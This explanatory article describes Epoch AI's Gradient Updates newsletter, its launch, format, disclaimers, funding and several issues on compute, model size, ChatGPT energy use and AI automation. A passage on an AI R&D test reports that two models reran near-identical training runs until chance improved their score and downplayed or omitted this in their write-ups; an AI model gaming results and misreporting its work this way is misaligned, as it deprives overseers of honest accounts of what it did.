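# Gradient Updates, Epoch AI's newsletter: launch, format and editorial purpose

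## What is Gradient Updates, and how did it begin?

Gradient Updates is a newsletter about artificial intelligence that the research institute Epoch AI has published since December 2024. Each issue is a signed essay on one question, such as how much energy ChatGPT uses or whether a shortage of computing power is coming. Epoch publishes the essays on its own website and on Substack, a platform for email newsletters. On the newsletter's web page, Epoch describes them as shorter, more opinionated commentary that reflects their authors' views and not necessarily its own. The name comes from machine learning, where a gradient update is one of the many small corrections that training makes to a model's internal numbers.

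### Epoch AI before the newsletter

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that collects data on AI and studies where the technology is heading. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered information on hundreds of machine learning models. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the volunteers thought the field had too much hype and too little measurement, and they founded the institute after the success of their 2022 paper on trends in training compute. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. Much of Epoch's work still examines how much compute exists, who has it and what it makes possible.

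By the end of 2024, Epoch AI had a public database of notable AI models and the hardware behind them, and had published some large studies. Its *2024 Impact Report* features two projects most prominently. One is FrontierMath, a private test of over a hundred very hard mathematics problems. Epoch built it with more than 70 mathematicians, and OpenAI sponsored it. The other is a long report on whether electric power, chip production, training data or communication delays would stop developers from using ever more compute. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that growth could quite likely continue until 2030, increasing training compute 10,000-fold, about the same increase as from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-4.

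Epoch already had a general newsletter. In its impact report, Epoch counted more than 3,500 "newsletter subscribers", up 410% in a year, which implies roughly 700 at the end of 2023. It did not specify which newsletter it meant, but Gradient Updates was only a few weeks old, so the figure mostly reflects the mailing list from before the launch and doesn't show how many people read the new essays. Epoch's other audiences were much larger, with 16,000 Twitter followers and 229,000 website users that year.

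### The launch

Erdil (2024) introduced the newsletter in *Announcing Gradient Updates* on Friday, 13 December 2024, and wrote that the first issue had come out "last Friday", so it dates from 6 December. The second issue has the same date as the announcement. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) gives 40 issues for 2025, ten times the 2024 figure, which implies about four in December 2024. That is consistent with weekly issues from 6 December, which would have produced four, but doesn't prove it, since Epoch may have rounded the multiple.

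Ege Erdil, then a senior researcher at Epoch, led the newsletter and wrote most of it at the start, but has since left the institute. In the announcement, he said each week's essay would cover one carefully chosen topic, rather than round up the week's headlines or report the latest investments and product releases. The essays would be less formal than a full paper or technical report but more substantial than the usual industry news brief, and would address questions that were both timely and enduring.

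Erdil gave two examples of the themes to come. One was the economics of "vertical disintegration" in the AI sector, where separate companies take over stages of production that a single company used to handle. The other was whether synthetic data and test-time compute could carry AI past the limits of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, most of it from the internet. Synthetic data is training material that AI models generate, and test-time compute is the computing power a finished model uses to work through a problem before it answers. OpenAI had released o1-preview and o1-mini, early "reasoning" models that use test-time compute to improve their accuracy, in September 2024, and researchers at the time were trying to work out how far the method would go.

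Epoch planned to continue the weekly newsletter in 2025 as part of a broader effort to publish more often and with more polish. Erdil invited readers to subscribe but didn't name a mailing service, so it is unclear whether the early emails went out through Substack. By October 2026, Gradient Updates had its own section on Epoch AI's Substack page.

### The first issue: export controls and China

The newsletter opened with Erdil's essay *What did US export controls mean for China's AI capabilities?* *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the US government first restricted particular Chinese firms, then in October 2022 limited the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment China could buy, and added further restrictions in 2023 and 2024. The last of these came on 2 December 2024, four days before Erdil's essay.

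Erdil wrote about how the controls on high-performance GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, affected Chinese companies' ability to develop and deploy AI models. These two tasks strain the hardware in different ways. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, spread over thousands of chips. Running the finished model for users, called inference, depends more on how quickly a chip can fetch the model's numbers from memory. A rule that limits how fast chips do arithmetic can therefore seriously hinder training while affecting inference much less.

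The American rules worked roughly that way until the week of the essay. According to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the 2022 and 2023 controls restricted the logic chips that do the arithmetic but put no country-wide limit on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside them. Chinese firms could still buy this memory in massive volumes until the December 2024 controls.

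Much of this is now out of date. For a time, the most powerful AI chip that Chinese firms could legally buy from Nvidia, the leading maker, was the H20, a version weakened for the Chinese market. The US government has since decided to let Nvidia sell them the H200. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20. China still has far less compute than the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in Epoch's digest email, *The Epoch Brief*, estimated that about 10% of global compute since 2022 had gone to China and 72% to the United States. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre.

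The shares don't show how much of that gap the export controls caused. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, a later issue on the same subject, describes two kinds of obstacles. American controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive to produce chips in bulk. The software for Chinese chips is also buggy and poorly documented, which would be a handicap under any policy. A shortage of chips doesn't necessarily lead to weak models, however. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that, according to Epoch AI, came close to American models only months older.

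### The second issue: why the best models had shrunk

*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) is about a reversal in the growth of language models. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI went from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 within two years, and to 1.8 trillion in GPT-4 after another two years and nine months. If the slower pace after GPT-3 had continued, the largest models of December 2024 would have been about four times the size of GPT-4, but Erdil argued that they were closer to a tenth of its size.

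AI companies mostly keep these numbers secret, so the argument had to rely on indirect evidence. Some developers release their models' parameters for anyone to download, which makes the counts public. The best such models at the time were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both beat the original GPT-4 on an index that combines many benchmarks. This shows that a much smaller model could outperform GPT-4, though not that OpenAI and Anthropic were selling one.

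For those two companies, Erdil used speed and price. A chip has to read the model's parameters to generate each token (a word or piece of a word), so a larger model is slower and costs more to run.

| Model | Output speed per user | Price per million output tokens | Size used or estimated by Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | – | $60 | 1.8 trillion |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 tokens a second | $30 | – |
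| GPT-4o | 100–150 tokens a second | $10 | about 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 tokens a second | $15 | about 400 billion |

Erdil estimated the sizes from prices and speeds, using an internal Epoch model of what it costs to run AI systems. Assuming an H200 chip costs $3 an hour, the model calculated how fast, and at what price, the chips could serve GPT-4 and hypothetical scaled-down copies of it. GPT-4o's speed and price matched a copy about an eighth of the size, which gave the estimate of 200 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was harder to estimate because a very well-tuned setup might have been just able to serve the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's price and speed without a loss. Erdil assumed that Anthropic charges well above cost, which implies a smaller model.

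Erdil warned that the figure for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two, and the error could be larger. OpenAI never disclosed the size of GPT-4, as The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* points out, so any error in the 1.8 trillion figure carries over to the estimate of one-eighth that size. The scaled-down copies also keep GPT-4's proportions, but a model that used a smaller fraction of its parameters for each token than GPT-4 does could be just as fast and cheap while being much larger in total. The direction of the change seems well supported, since the speeds, the prices and the open models all indicate it, but the individual numbers are educated guesses.

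Erdil gave four reasons why models had become smaller. The most important for the business was growing demand. Training happens once, but a company pays to run a model every time somebody uses it, and the number of users rose sharply after ChatGPT. With more users, it becomes worth training a smaller model on more text than would be efficient if training were the only cost. Meta did this with Llama 3, whose 70-billion-parameter version used more training compute than the Llama 2 version of the same size. Companies could also shrink a model by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, and Erdil thought it likely that both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were made this way.

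Meanwhile, researchers had corrected earlier findings about how large a model to train with a given amount of compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token) times the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other. A 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues favoured large models, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that smaller models trained on more data did better, a result known as the Chinchilla scaling law. This finding would have made models smaller even without a change in demand.

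The remaining causes are the subjects Erdil had promised in the announcement. A reasoning model might write ten tokens of working for every token the user sees, so generating text at human reading speed is no longer fast enough, and developers have a reason to prefer small, quick models. Synthetic data also lets them use compute to produce better training text instead of increasing the model's size.

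Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, because the correction to the scaling laws could happen only once and demand was unlikely to jump so sharply again. Better chips would also favour larger models, since a large model gains more from extra thinking time than a small one, which may become incoherent on long problems. Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, probably due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. After that, growth would probably be slow, with a 60% chance that the largest models would grow less than tenfold over the following three years. This was partly because of cost. Existing hardware could serve a model of 100 trillion parameters at perhaps $3,000 per million output tokens, but that is close to the cost of hiring a person for the task. Erdil expected most customers to do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters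 and more thinking time, but called this speculation.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish the sizes of GPT-5 or Claude 4, so nobody can score the 80% forecast directly, and the other forecast's three-year window runs into 2028. The available evidence suggests slow growth. The consultancy Omdia estimated, in a release carried by BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026), that the parameter counts of frontier models had risen only about 5% a year since 2021. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a GPT-4 ten times the size of GPT-3, and it probably reflects a different way of counting. Capabilities have certainly kept improving. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models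 without reasoning.

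## How does an issue differ from Epoch's reports, Data Insights and podcast?

The main difference is that Epoch AI presents its reports and Data Insights as its own work, but treats an issue of Gradient Updates as the view of the people who signed it. The formats are otherwise similar, and many of the same researchers write for all of them, under their own names and often on the same subjects.

| Format | Length | Contents | Who signs it | Does Epoch stand behind it? | Example |
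|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 23 minutes' reading for one older report | A longer study of one question or dataset | Usually named researchers, sometimes "The Epoch AI Team" | Yes, by implication | *AI in 2030* |
| Data Insight | A graph and a short text | One finding | Named researchers | Yes; Epoch recommends the format for citation | People spot AI images from recent models 54% of the time |
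| Gradient Updates issue | About 3,000 words plus an appendix for one issue | An argument about one question | Named authors, including some guests | Not necessarily | *Is a compute crunch coming?* |
| The Epoch Brief | Roughly 4,500 to 8,500 characters in three editions | Summaries of recent work, with links | Epoch staff, lately Elliot Stewart | Yes, apart from the views in the essays it summarises | The Brief of 8 July 2026 |
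| Epoch After Hours | About one to four hours | An interview or debate | Named speakers | The speakers give their own opinions | *Forecasting AI progress until 2040* |

Length is a poor way to tell an issue from a report. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), an issue from February of that year, has about 3,000 words of main text by its author's estimate, and around 5,500 words (33,000 characters) with the appendix. Epoch AI's old website listed a reading time of 23 minutes for a report about AI models for biological sequences, which is also about 5,500 words at 240 words a minute.

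The formats also share writers. Josh You wrote a Data Insight showing that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and, with Lynette Bye, an August 2026 issue on how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are increasing their revenue. In February 2026, Greg Burnham and Florian Brand published a report on benchmarks that try to measure economically valuable work. They concluded, in the summary on Epoch AI's publications list, that progress on these benchmarks will go along with economic usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation. Burnham's August issue, *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, discusses what people should want from a benchmark, which makes it closer to a research agenda than the report's assessment of existing ones.

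Epoch calls its reports "formal", but its descriptions of the formats don't mention peer review, and it is unclear what internal checks each format gets. In the ChatGPT issue, the author credited two colleagues, Alex Erben and Ege Erdil, with substantial help on the research and calculations, and linked a spreadsheet of alternative assumptions. Readers can use the spreadsheet to check the arithmetic, but Erben and Erdil were not independent reviewers, since they helped make the estimate.

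A paper can still give readers more to test than an issue can. Erdil's second issue relied on an internal Epoch model of what it costs to run AI systems. In mid-2025, Epoch AI announced a paper with a full model of the same subject, including general rules that other researchers could try to refute. One rule is that the speed at which a company can serve a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the model's size, so a model four times as large would run at about half the speed.

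### What the views disclaimer allows

The notice comes in two versions. On the newsletter's web page, Epoch AI contrasts the essays with its "formal reports and papers" and says the essays "are not necessarily endorsed by Epoch as a whole". The contrast implies that Epoch does endorse the reports and papers. In the July 2026 Brief, Epoch AI left out the comparison and wrote only that the essays "do not necessarily reflect the views of Epoch AI as a whole".

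The web page's comparison leaves out Data Insights, but Epoch AI (2026) described them in its 2025 impact report as "short, authoritative data investigations" intended as citable sources. It described Gradient Updates as commentary and, "when appropriate", speculation by individual authors, with some guest posts.

The wording of the July Brief reflects this difference. In one of its two Data Insights, researcher Luke Emberson "finds" that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can discover such flaws by itself. In the Gradient Updates issue, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho "argue" against predictions that automated AI research will soon bring nanotechnology or swarms of solar collectors around stars. They object that such predictions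 often consider only how capable AI will become and neglect how hard the technology is to build.

The verbs fit, but the distinction isn't absolute, because a Data Insight can also contain judgment, though less than an issue does. Emberson's counts vulnerabilities, but it also suggests that AI caused the spike, which is an inference from the timing.

The disclaimer also helps Epoch publish opinions while the institute stays neutral. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that it takes no position on AI policy and makes no official recommendations, but encourages staff to offer their personal opinions. Those opinions vary a lot. Sevilla noted that one co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Another, Tamay Besiroglu, had left with three other employees to start Mechanize, a company that aims to make it possible to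 automate work with AI. Staff with such different views would struggle to agree on a shared position on most questions the newsletter covers.

Epoch AI's profile page for its director, Jaime Sevilla, lists a September 2025 issue he wrote with three colleagues about why OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Sevilla also co-wrote *Is a compute crunch coming?* in May 2026. The disclaimer covers both, but a reader could reasonably give an essay by the director more weight as a sign of what Epoch thinks.

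### The podcast

Epoch's staff can also disagree with one another on its podcast, *Epoch After Hours*, which promises its researchers' "candid takes on the present and future of AI". Epoch released five episodes in 2025 and a sixth in January 2026. The episodes are long. The January one, with the mathematician Daniel Litt, runs 2 hours 11 minutes, and another runs 4 hours 3 minutes.

The podcast's subjects overlap heavily with those of the essays. In a 2025 episode, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then also at Epoch, debated how long it would take to reach AI that can do most of what people can. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett thought that only a few major obstacles remained and that more compute and data would account for much of the remaining progress. Erdil expected more obstacles to turn up and thought that AI would need a new approach beyond scaling up existing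 designs. He saw models' failures at simple planning puzzles as evidence of deep gaps in their abilities, while Barnett expected developers to fix the problem sooner.

Erdil also argued for timelines of several decades in a Gradient Updates issue that spring. The essay gives only Erdil's side, without the replies from Barnett that listeners hear in the debate. Because the question is so uncertain, the debate is probably the better introduction, though it takes much longer to get through.

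Conversations can also lead to essays. In October 2025, Ho interviewed the economist Philip Trammell about what economic theory can contribute to the study of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They published an issue together in June 2026, *Controlling the capital after AGI*.

### Distribution on Substack and the website

In its September 2025 Brief, Epoch AI (2025) announced that it was bringing all its content to Substack because readers kept asking for a way to receive everything. It set up separate subscriptions for Gradient Updates, Data Insights, Papers & Reports, Epoch After Hours, The Epoch Brief and general announcements. Subscribers get all of them by default, so people who sign up for Epoch's data also receive its opinion essays, from the same sender, unless they opt out.

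In October 2026, Epoch AI's Substack had tabs for only The Epoch Brief, Gradient Updates and Epoch After Hours. Its front page listed posts by title, date and author, without the labels that Epoch's website gives each item, such as "Report", "Data Insight" or "Newsletter". An August 2026 essay on how US statistics understate the output of chip designers such as Nvidia appeared on Substack but isn't in the website's list of Gradient Updates issues.

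That list ends on 27 August 2026, but signed essays continued on Substack until at least 9 October. In early December, the ten most recent items in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* were all reports, Data Insights or Topic Overviews (introductory guides).

### How readers and journalists credit the essays

News outlets don't seem to have noticed the distinction between Epoch and its authors. The clearest case is the issue on ChatGPT's energy use, which put a typical query at about 0.3 watt-hours. ProPakistani's *ChatGPT's Energy Consumption is Lower Than Expected* (2025) called it a study and credited the finding to "Epoch AI, a nonprofit AI research group". Windows Central's *Shockingly, ChatGPT doesn't consume as much power as previously thought* called it "a new report by Epoch AI", although Epoch distinguishes its reports from the newsletter. PC Gamer's *New research says ChatGPT likely consumes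 10 times less energy* also named Epoch as the source, but it included the warning that the estimate involved "a lot of uncertainty".

ProPakistani and Windows Central did mention Josh You, who wrote the issue. But they introduced him as a data analyst at Epoch, which if anything makes the estimate sound more like a finding by Epoch itself.

The journalists had some excuse, because the main text of the issue has no views disclaimer and uses "we" throughout. A note at the top defines "we" as the collective judgment of the contributors, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean Epoch. The issue also refers to the size of GPT-4o as something "we previously estimated". That estimate came from Erdil's second issue. Erdil contributed to both, so the wording is defensible, but it still reads like an institute citing its own results.

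Mistakenly crediting the institute with a calculation probably does little harm if the assumptions are shown, because readers can judge the numbers regardless of whose name is on them. The mistake would matter more for an essay about policy, where it would give the institute a position that it says it doesn't take.

Epoch's own publicity has also made the distinction less clear. In December 2025 it ranked its ten most popular Data Insights and Gradient Updates in a single list and called both "short form investigations". In its 2025 impact report, it quoted Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who credited "Epoch's analysis and commentary" with helping to inform policy reports. Taking credit for useful essays is natural, but it makes it harder for Epoch to present the opinions as the authors' alone.

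Some readers may still see a shared outlook at Epoch despite the separate bylines. One reader, aog, praised the institute in *aog's Shortform* for "creating its own intellectual culture", and described such cultures as groups that develop complementary ideas together.

Epoch does not appear to have addressed the attribution problem directly. Its *For press* page offers journalists a ready-made description of the institute, including that it "does not advocate for any specific policy position", but no advice on how to credit a signed essay. The Brief has improved on this point, as its July 2026 edition had a views disclaimer, while the mid-2025 and September 2025 editions summarised the essays without one. Epoch has also returned to the energy question in a Topic Overview, which puts a 100-word message to a free chatbot at around 0.6 watt-hours. That is probably the safer source for citing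 Epoch itself, though the two figures cover different models and kinds of query.

### Funders, clients and investments

Opinion essays depend heavily on their authors' judgment, so readers have more reason than usual to ask about financial interests. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donors who have given at least $70,000. Of the money with a stated amount, more than 95% came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch also lists paying clients, but not what they paid. They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which develop the models that the essays discuss, and investors such as Bridgewater and Sequoia. When choosing partners, Epoch considers, among other things, whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

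Some issues have covered subjects connected to these relationships. One 2025 issue was about whether AI was already superhuman at FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI had commissioned from Epoch. Sevilla has admitted that Epoch handled disclosure of that deal badly, revealing OpenAI's funding only to contributors who explicitly asked. Sevilla promised to inform all contributors in future and to name the funders whenever Epoch releases a benchmark, but did not mention essays about benchmarks.

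Another 2025 issue, on the difficulties of basing AI policy on compute, was a collaboration with Google DeepMind's AI Policy Perspectives team. Such policies typically place duties on companies that train models with more than a set amount of compute, so Google DeepMind had a stake in the subject. Epoch named the collaborators when it announced the issue in the September Brief, so readers could at least take this into account.

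Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio. Two 2026 issues of Gradient Updates were about whether a compute shortage was coming and whether a lack of financing would slow the growth of AI compute, and both questions matter to the value of those stocks. There is no evidence that the investments influenced either essay. But Epoch's page covers only the institute's holdings, not those of individual authors, even though, under the disclaimer, the authors are responsible for the opinions.

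## How does an issue make its argument?

Epoch holds authors responsible for their own issues, so readers have to judge an issue mostly by its reasoning, which varies a lot in kind. Josh You calculated ChatGPT's energy use, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made an economic argument about where the value of AI will come from, and Anson Ho tried to get AI to do parts of his own job.

### Josh You's energy estimate

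In early 2025, people commonly claimed that a ChatGPT query takes about 3 watt-hours of electricity, ten times as much as a Google search. Josh You suspected that this was too high and redid the calculation in an issue published on 7 February 2025. OpenAI had not released the size or power draw of its models, so he started from the number of operations a language model performs, which is about two per active parameter for each token it generates. He used the length of an answer and the speed of the chips to work out the chip time per query, then multiplied that time by the chips' power draw to get the energy.

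| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | GPT-4o has 400 billion parameters and uses a quarter of them for each token | 100 billion |
| Operations per answer | Two per active parameter, 500 tokens (about 400 words) | 100 trillion |
| Chip time at full speed | An Nvidia H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second | 0.1 seconds |
| Actual chip time | Chips achieve 10% of full speed | 1 second |
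| Energy | 1,500 watts per chip, including server and data centre overhead, at 70% of peak power | 1,050 watt-seconds, or about 0.3 watt-hours |

The energy estimate assumes that chips run at 10% of full speed, and halving that figure would double the estimate. Josh You checked the figure against the price of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that any company can host, so competition should keep its price close to cost. At full speed, a chip rented for $2 an hour could produce a million tokens for about 22 cents. The average price was $3.50, about 16 times as much, which suggests a utilisation nearer 6% than 10%. The check supports the estimate better than these percentages suggest, because it uses the chip's 8-bit speed, which is twice the 16-bit speed used in the main calculation. In operations per second, the prices imply about 130 trillion, and the energy estimate assumes 99 trillion.

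Josh You made several of the other assumptions deliberately pessimistic. He doubled Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and assumed longer answers than those in a large dataset of chatbot conversations, which averaged under 270 tokens. Changing only those two numbers lowers the result to about 0.08 watt-hours. He gave a plausible range of roughly 0.1 to 4 watt-hours, so the old figure was still possible.

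The estimate also applies only to short, typed questions. When a model processes its input, it relates every token to the others, and the computation this takes grows with the square of the input's length. Josh You estimated that a query with a 10,000-token document attached uses about 2.5 watt-hours and one with 100,000 tokens almost 40, though he noted that better algorithms could reduce this.

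The 3 watt-hour figure came from the researcher Alex de Vries, who in 2023 converted another firm's estimate of ChatGPT's computing costs into energy. That estimate assumed 2,000 tokens per answer and a model with 175 billion active parameters, running on older chips. The longer answers account for a factor of four and the larger model for another 1.75, which together explain most of the tenfold gap. Global Footprint Network (2026) points out that the 2023 estimate was about how much power ChatGPT's infrastructure might be using, while later ones are about a representative query on modern equipment. This partly defends the old number, but 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 words, which was probably too long for a typical answer even in 2023.

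Companies with access to the real data soon published their own figures. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post quoted by Willison (2025) that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. Google reported that the median Gemini prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) counted Altman's figure as corroboration and noted that Google's was similar.

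Both figures support the order of magnitude and make 3 watt-hours hard to defend for a typical query in 2025. The close match is partly luck, though. Mytton objects in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query* that Altman didn't define an "average query", which could be one exchange or a whole conversation. Google's figure is a median, which a few very long prompts would barely affect. Figures like these also go out of date quickly. According to Global Footprint Network, Google reported that its median had fallen 33-fold in a year, which implies nearly 8 watt-hours in May 2024. An outside estimate of 0.3 for Gemini at that point would have been too low by a factor of more than 20.

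Epoch's more recent figure of 0.6 watt-hours, from *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Josh You had discussed that energy separately and left it out of the earlier figure of 0.3. Even at 0.6, an average American household would have to send over 400 messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use. Agents such as Claude Code use substantially more per task, because they read longer inputs and do more reasoning.

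Ostrovsky put AI's total use at only a few percent of US power consumption in mid-2026, but the power needs of data centres were roughly doubling every year. If that continues, American AI data centres could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Running constantly at that level, they would use about a fifth as much electricity as the whole country did in 2024. Josh You had earlier cited estimates of around 10% for 2030 and said he didn't dismiss the long-run concern. Both pieces expect AI's share to grow, but Ostrovsky's later projection is considerably higher.

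### Erdil and Barnett on broad automation

The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all singled out scientific research as a main way for AI to benefit the world. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 issue, Erdil and Barnett called this view influential but "very likely wrong". They accepted that a technology that automated all research and development (R&D) and nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. But they thought the same technology would be worth more if it did the work outside R&D.

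Their first premise is that R&D contributes less to growth than people assume. Labour productivity, the output from an hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year in the United States from 1988 to 2022. In official statistics, private R&D accounts for only 0.2 percentage points of that. Erdil and Barnett used a separate study to add about the same amount for public R&D, for a total of roughly a fifth of productivity growth. About half of the growth came from capital deepening, meaning more and better equipment per worker, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

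Labour, by contrast, is the economy's largest expense. Erdil and Barnett estimated that 1% more labour raises US output by about 0.6%, around five times the effect of 1% more R&D. They also tried an assumption more favourable to R&D, crediting it with all the productivity growth that labour and capital don't explain. This raised its estimated effect to about 0.3%, still half that of labour.

These numbers apply to small changes in an economy where people do the research, so they are a weak guide to what would happen if research increased a thousandfold, the case that interests the heads of the AI companies. Erdil and Barnett recognised that AI might break the historical pattern, and spent most of the essay on two reasons why it could.

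One possibility is that AI automates its own development. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more virtual researchers, who would find still better algorithms, and so on. In earlier work, Epoch researchers had estimated about a 50% chance of this runaway process if research needed only researchers. Erdil and Barnett thought research also needs experiments, and therefore compute.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, adding researchers without adding compute eventually achieves almost nothing. Nobody had a good estimate for AI research, so Erdil and Barnett borrowed a value of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value and a fixed stock of compute, a standard economic model that weights the two inputs equally implies that even unlimited researchers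 could raise research output only about fivefold. At 1 or above, there would be no such ceiling. The argument therefore depends heavily on the borrowed value, and Erdil and Barnett conceded that the evidence was of low quality.

The other reason is that research might be unusually easy to automate because it is mostly reasoning. To test this, they went through 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists, and judged that only six, including just one of the five most important, needed abstract reasoning alone. Others involved handling toxic materials or preparing tissue samples. They concluded that by the time AI could do all of this, it would already have taken over many routine jobs, so the public would see waves of job losses well before any explosion in science.

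Erdil and Barnett's labels are debatable (they classed planning and directing studies as more than reasoning), but their choice of occupation is a bigger problem. An AI researcher doesn't handle tissue samples, and the feedback loop needs only AI researchers. Erdil and Barnett did have GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations in a similar way, and argued that research also takes long-term planning and skilled use of software. But AI companies were working hard to remove those obstacles.

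*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, focuses on this weak point and gives several reasons why AI companies might automate their own research early. Their researchers are so expensive that replacing them would be worthwhile even if the first AI workers cost a lot to run. The companies also know the work well, have records of it to train on, and face few regulations. Research tolerates mistakes better than surgery does, because it depends on the best idea rather than the average one. The response adds that governments may care more about chips, cyberattacks and weapons than about total output, and that Erdil and Barnett overlooked a second feedback loop, in which AI improves chip technology. The response's author still recommended the essay and was only modestly confident in the opposite conclusion.

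Barnett doesn't seem to have answered that response directly, but he replied to critics on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion under *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. One asked whether curing all disease wouldn't be worth more than any amount of automation. Barnett answered that technological progress isn't the same as R&D, because new technologies also need infrastructure, tools and ordinary labour. He restated the thesis as a comparison, saying that automating R&D alone would raise output significantly less than automating all other labour. That version is clearer and easier to defend, but it doesn't address most of the Forum response, since automating R&D could add less to output and still happen first, which could determine everything that follows.

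Evidence from 2026 gives some support to Erdil and Barnett's view that AI research is hard to automate. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet*, Owen and Bye (2026) described a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new training technique. The benchmark was a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the paper's gains after adjusting for slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and downplayed or omitted this in their write-ups. Even GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that appeared to have memorised the paper, did not match its results.

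This was a test against a single paper, and Owen and Bye stressed that progress had been exceptionally fast. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar difficulty, also tentatively. Neither result shows how much AI speeds up research that people direct. Owen and Bye noted that models could already write research software, create datasets and optimise a defined metric. A commenter on the Forum response had made a related complaint that Erdil and Barnett treated work as either automated or not and neglected what people and AI can do together.

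Later issues have tried to replace that binary with finer distinctions. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, from June 2026, divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. This fills the gap that the medical scientists left, although the ratings are still the authors' judgments. In an essay listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Philip Trammell has suggested another possible bottleneck, which is that millions of virtual researchers would achieve less than their number implies if nobody could divide up their work and recombine it well.

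### Anson Ho's attempt to automate his own job

If Erdil and Barnett are right, early signs of large-scale automation should appear in ordinary office work. Ho examined such work in *How close is AI to taking my job*, an issue from 6 February 2026. He began by noting that GPT-5.2 had matched human experts on GDPval, an expensive OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, yet the economic effects of AI were still small. He attributed this gap to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that are quick to grade, and proposed giving up some rigour and trying AI on real work.

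He chose three tasks that Epoch staff had actually done, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get AI to do it, and forecast when he would be happy to use the result.

| Task | What happened | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for an economic model with over 40 parameters | Claude Code made a working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
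| Write an article from survey data, with two rounds of comments | Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a readable draft with so many errors that Ho preferred to start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho extrapolated trends for two of the three forecasts. The research group METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take people. Ho expected this length to reach about a day by the end of 2026, but thought rebuilding the website would take a person several days. For tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, as publishing does, the lengths were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast, doubling roughly twice a year. He saw no clear trend for the article and admitted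 to "vibes-based forecasting". The publishing task gave AI surprising trouble, though it took Ho about two hours and was mostly copying and pasting. At one point the cursor was over the button that would have sent the garbled footnotes to over ten thousand subscribers.

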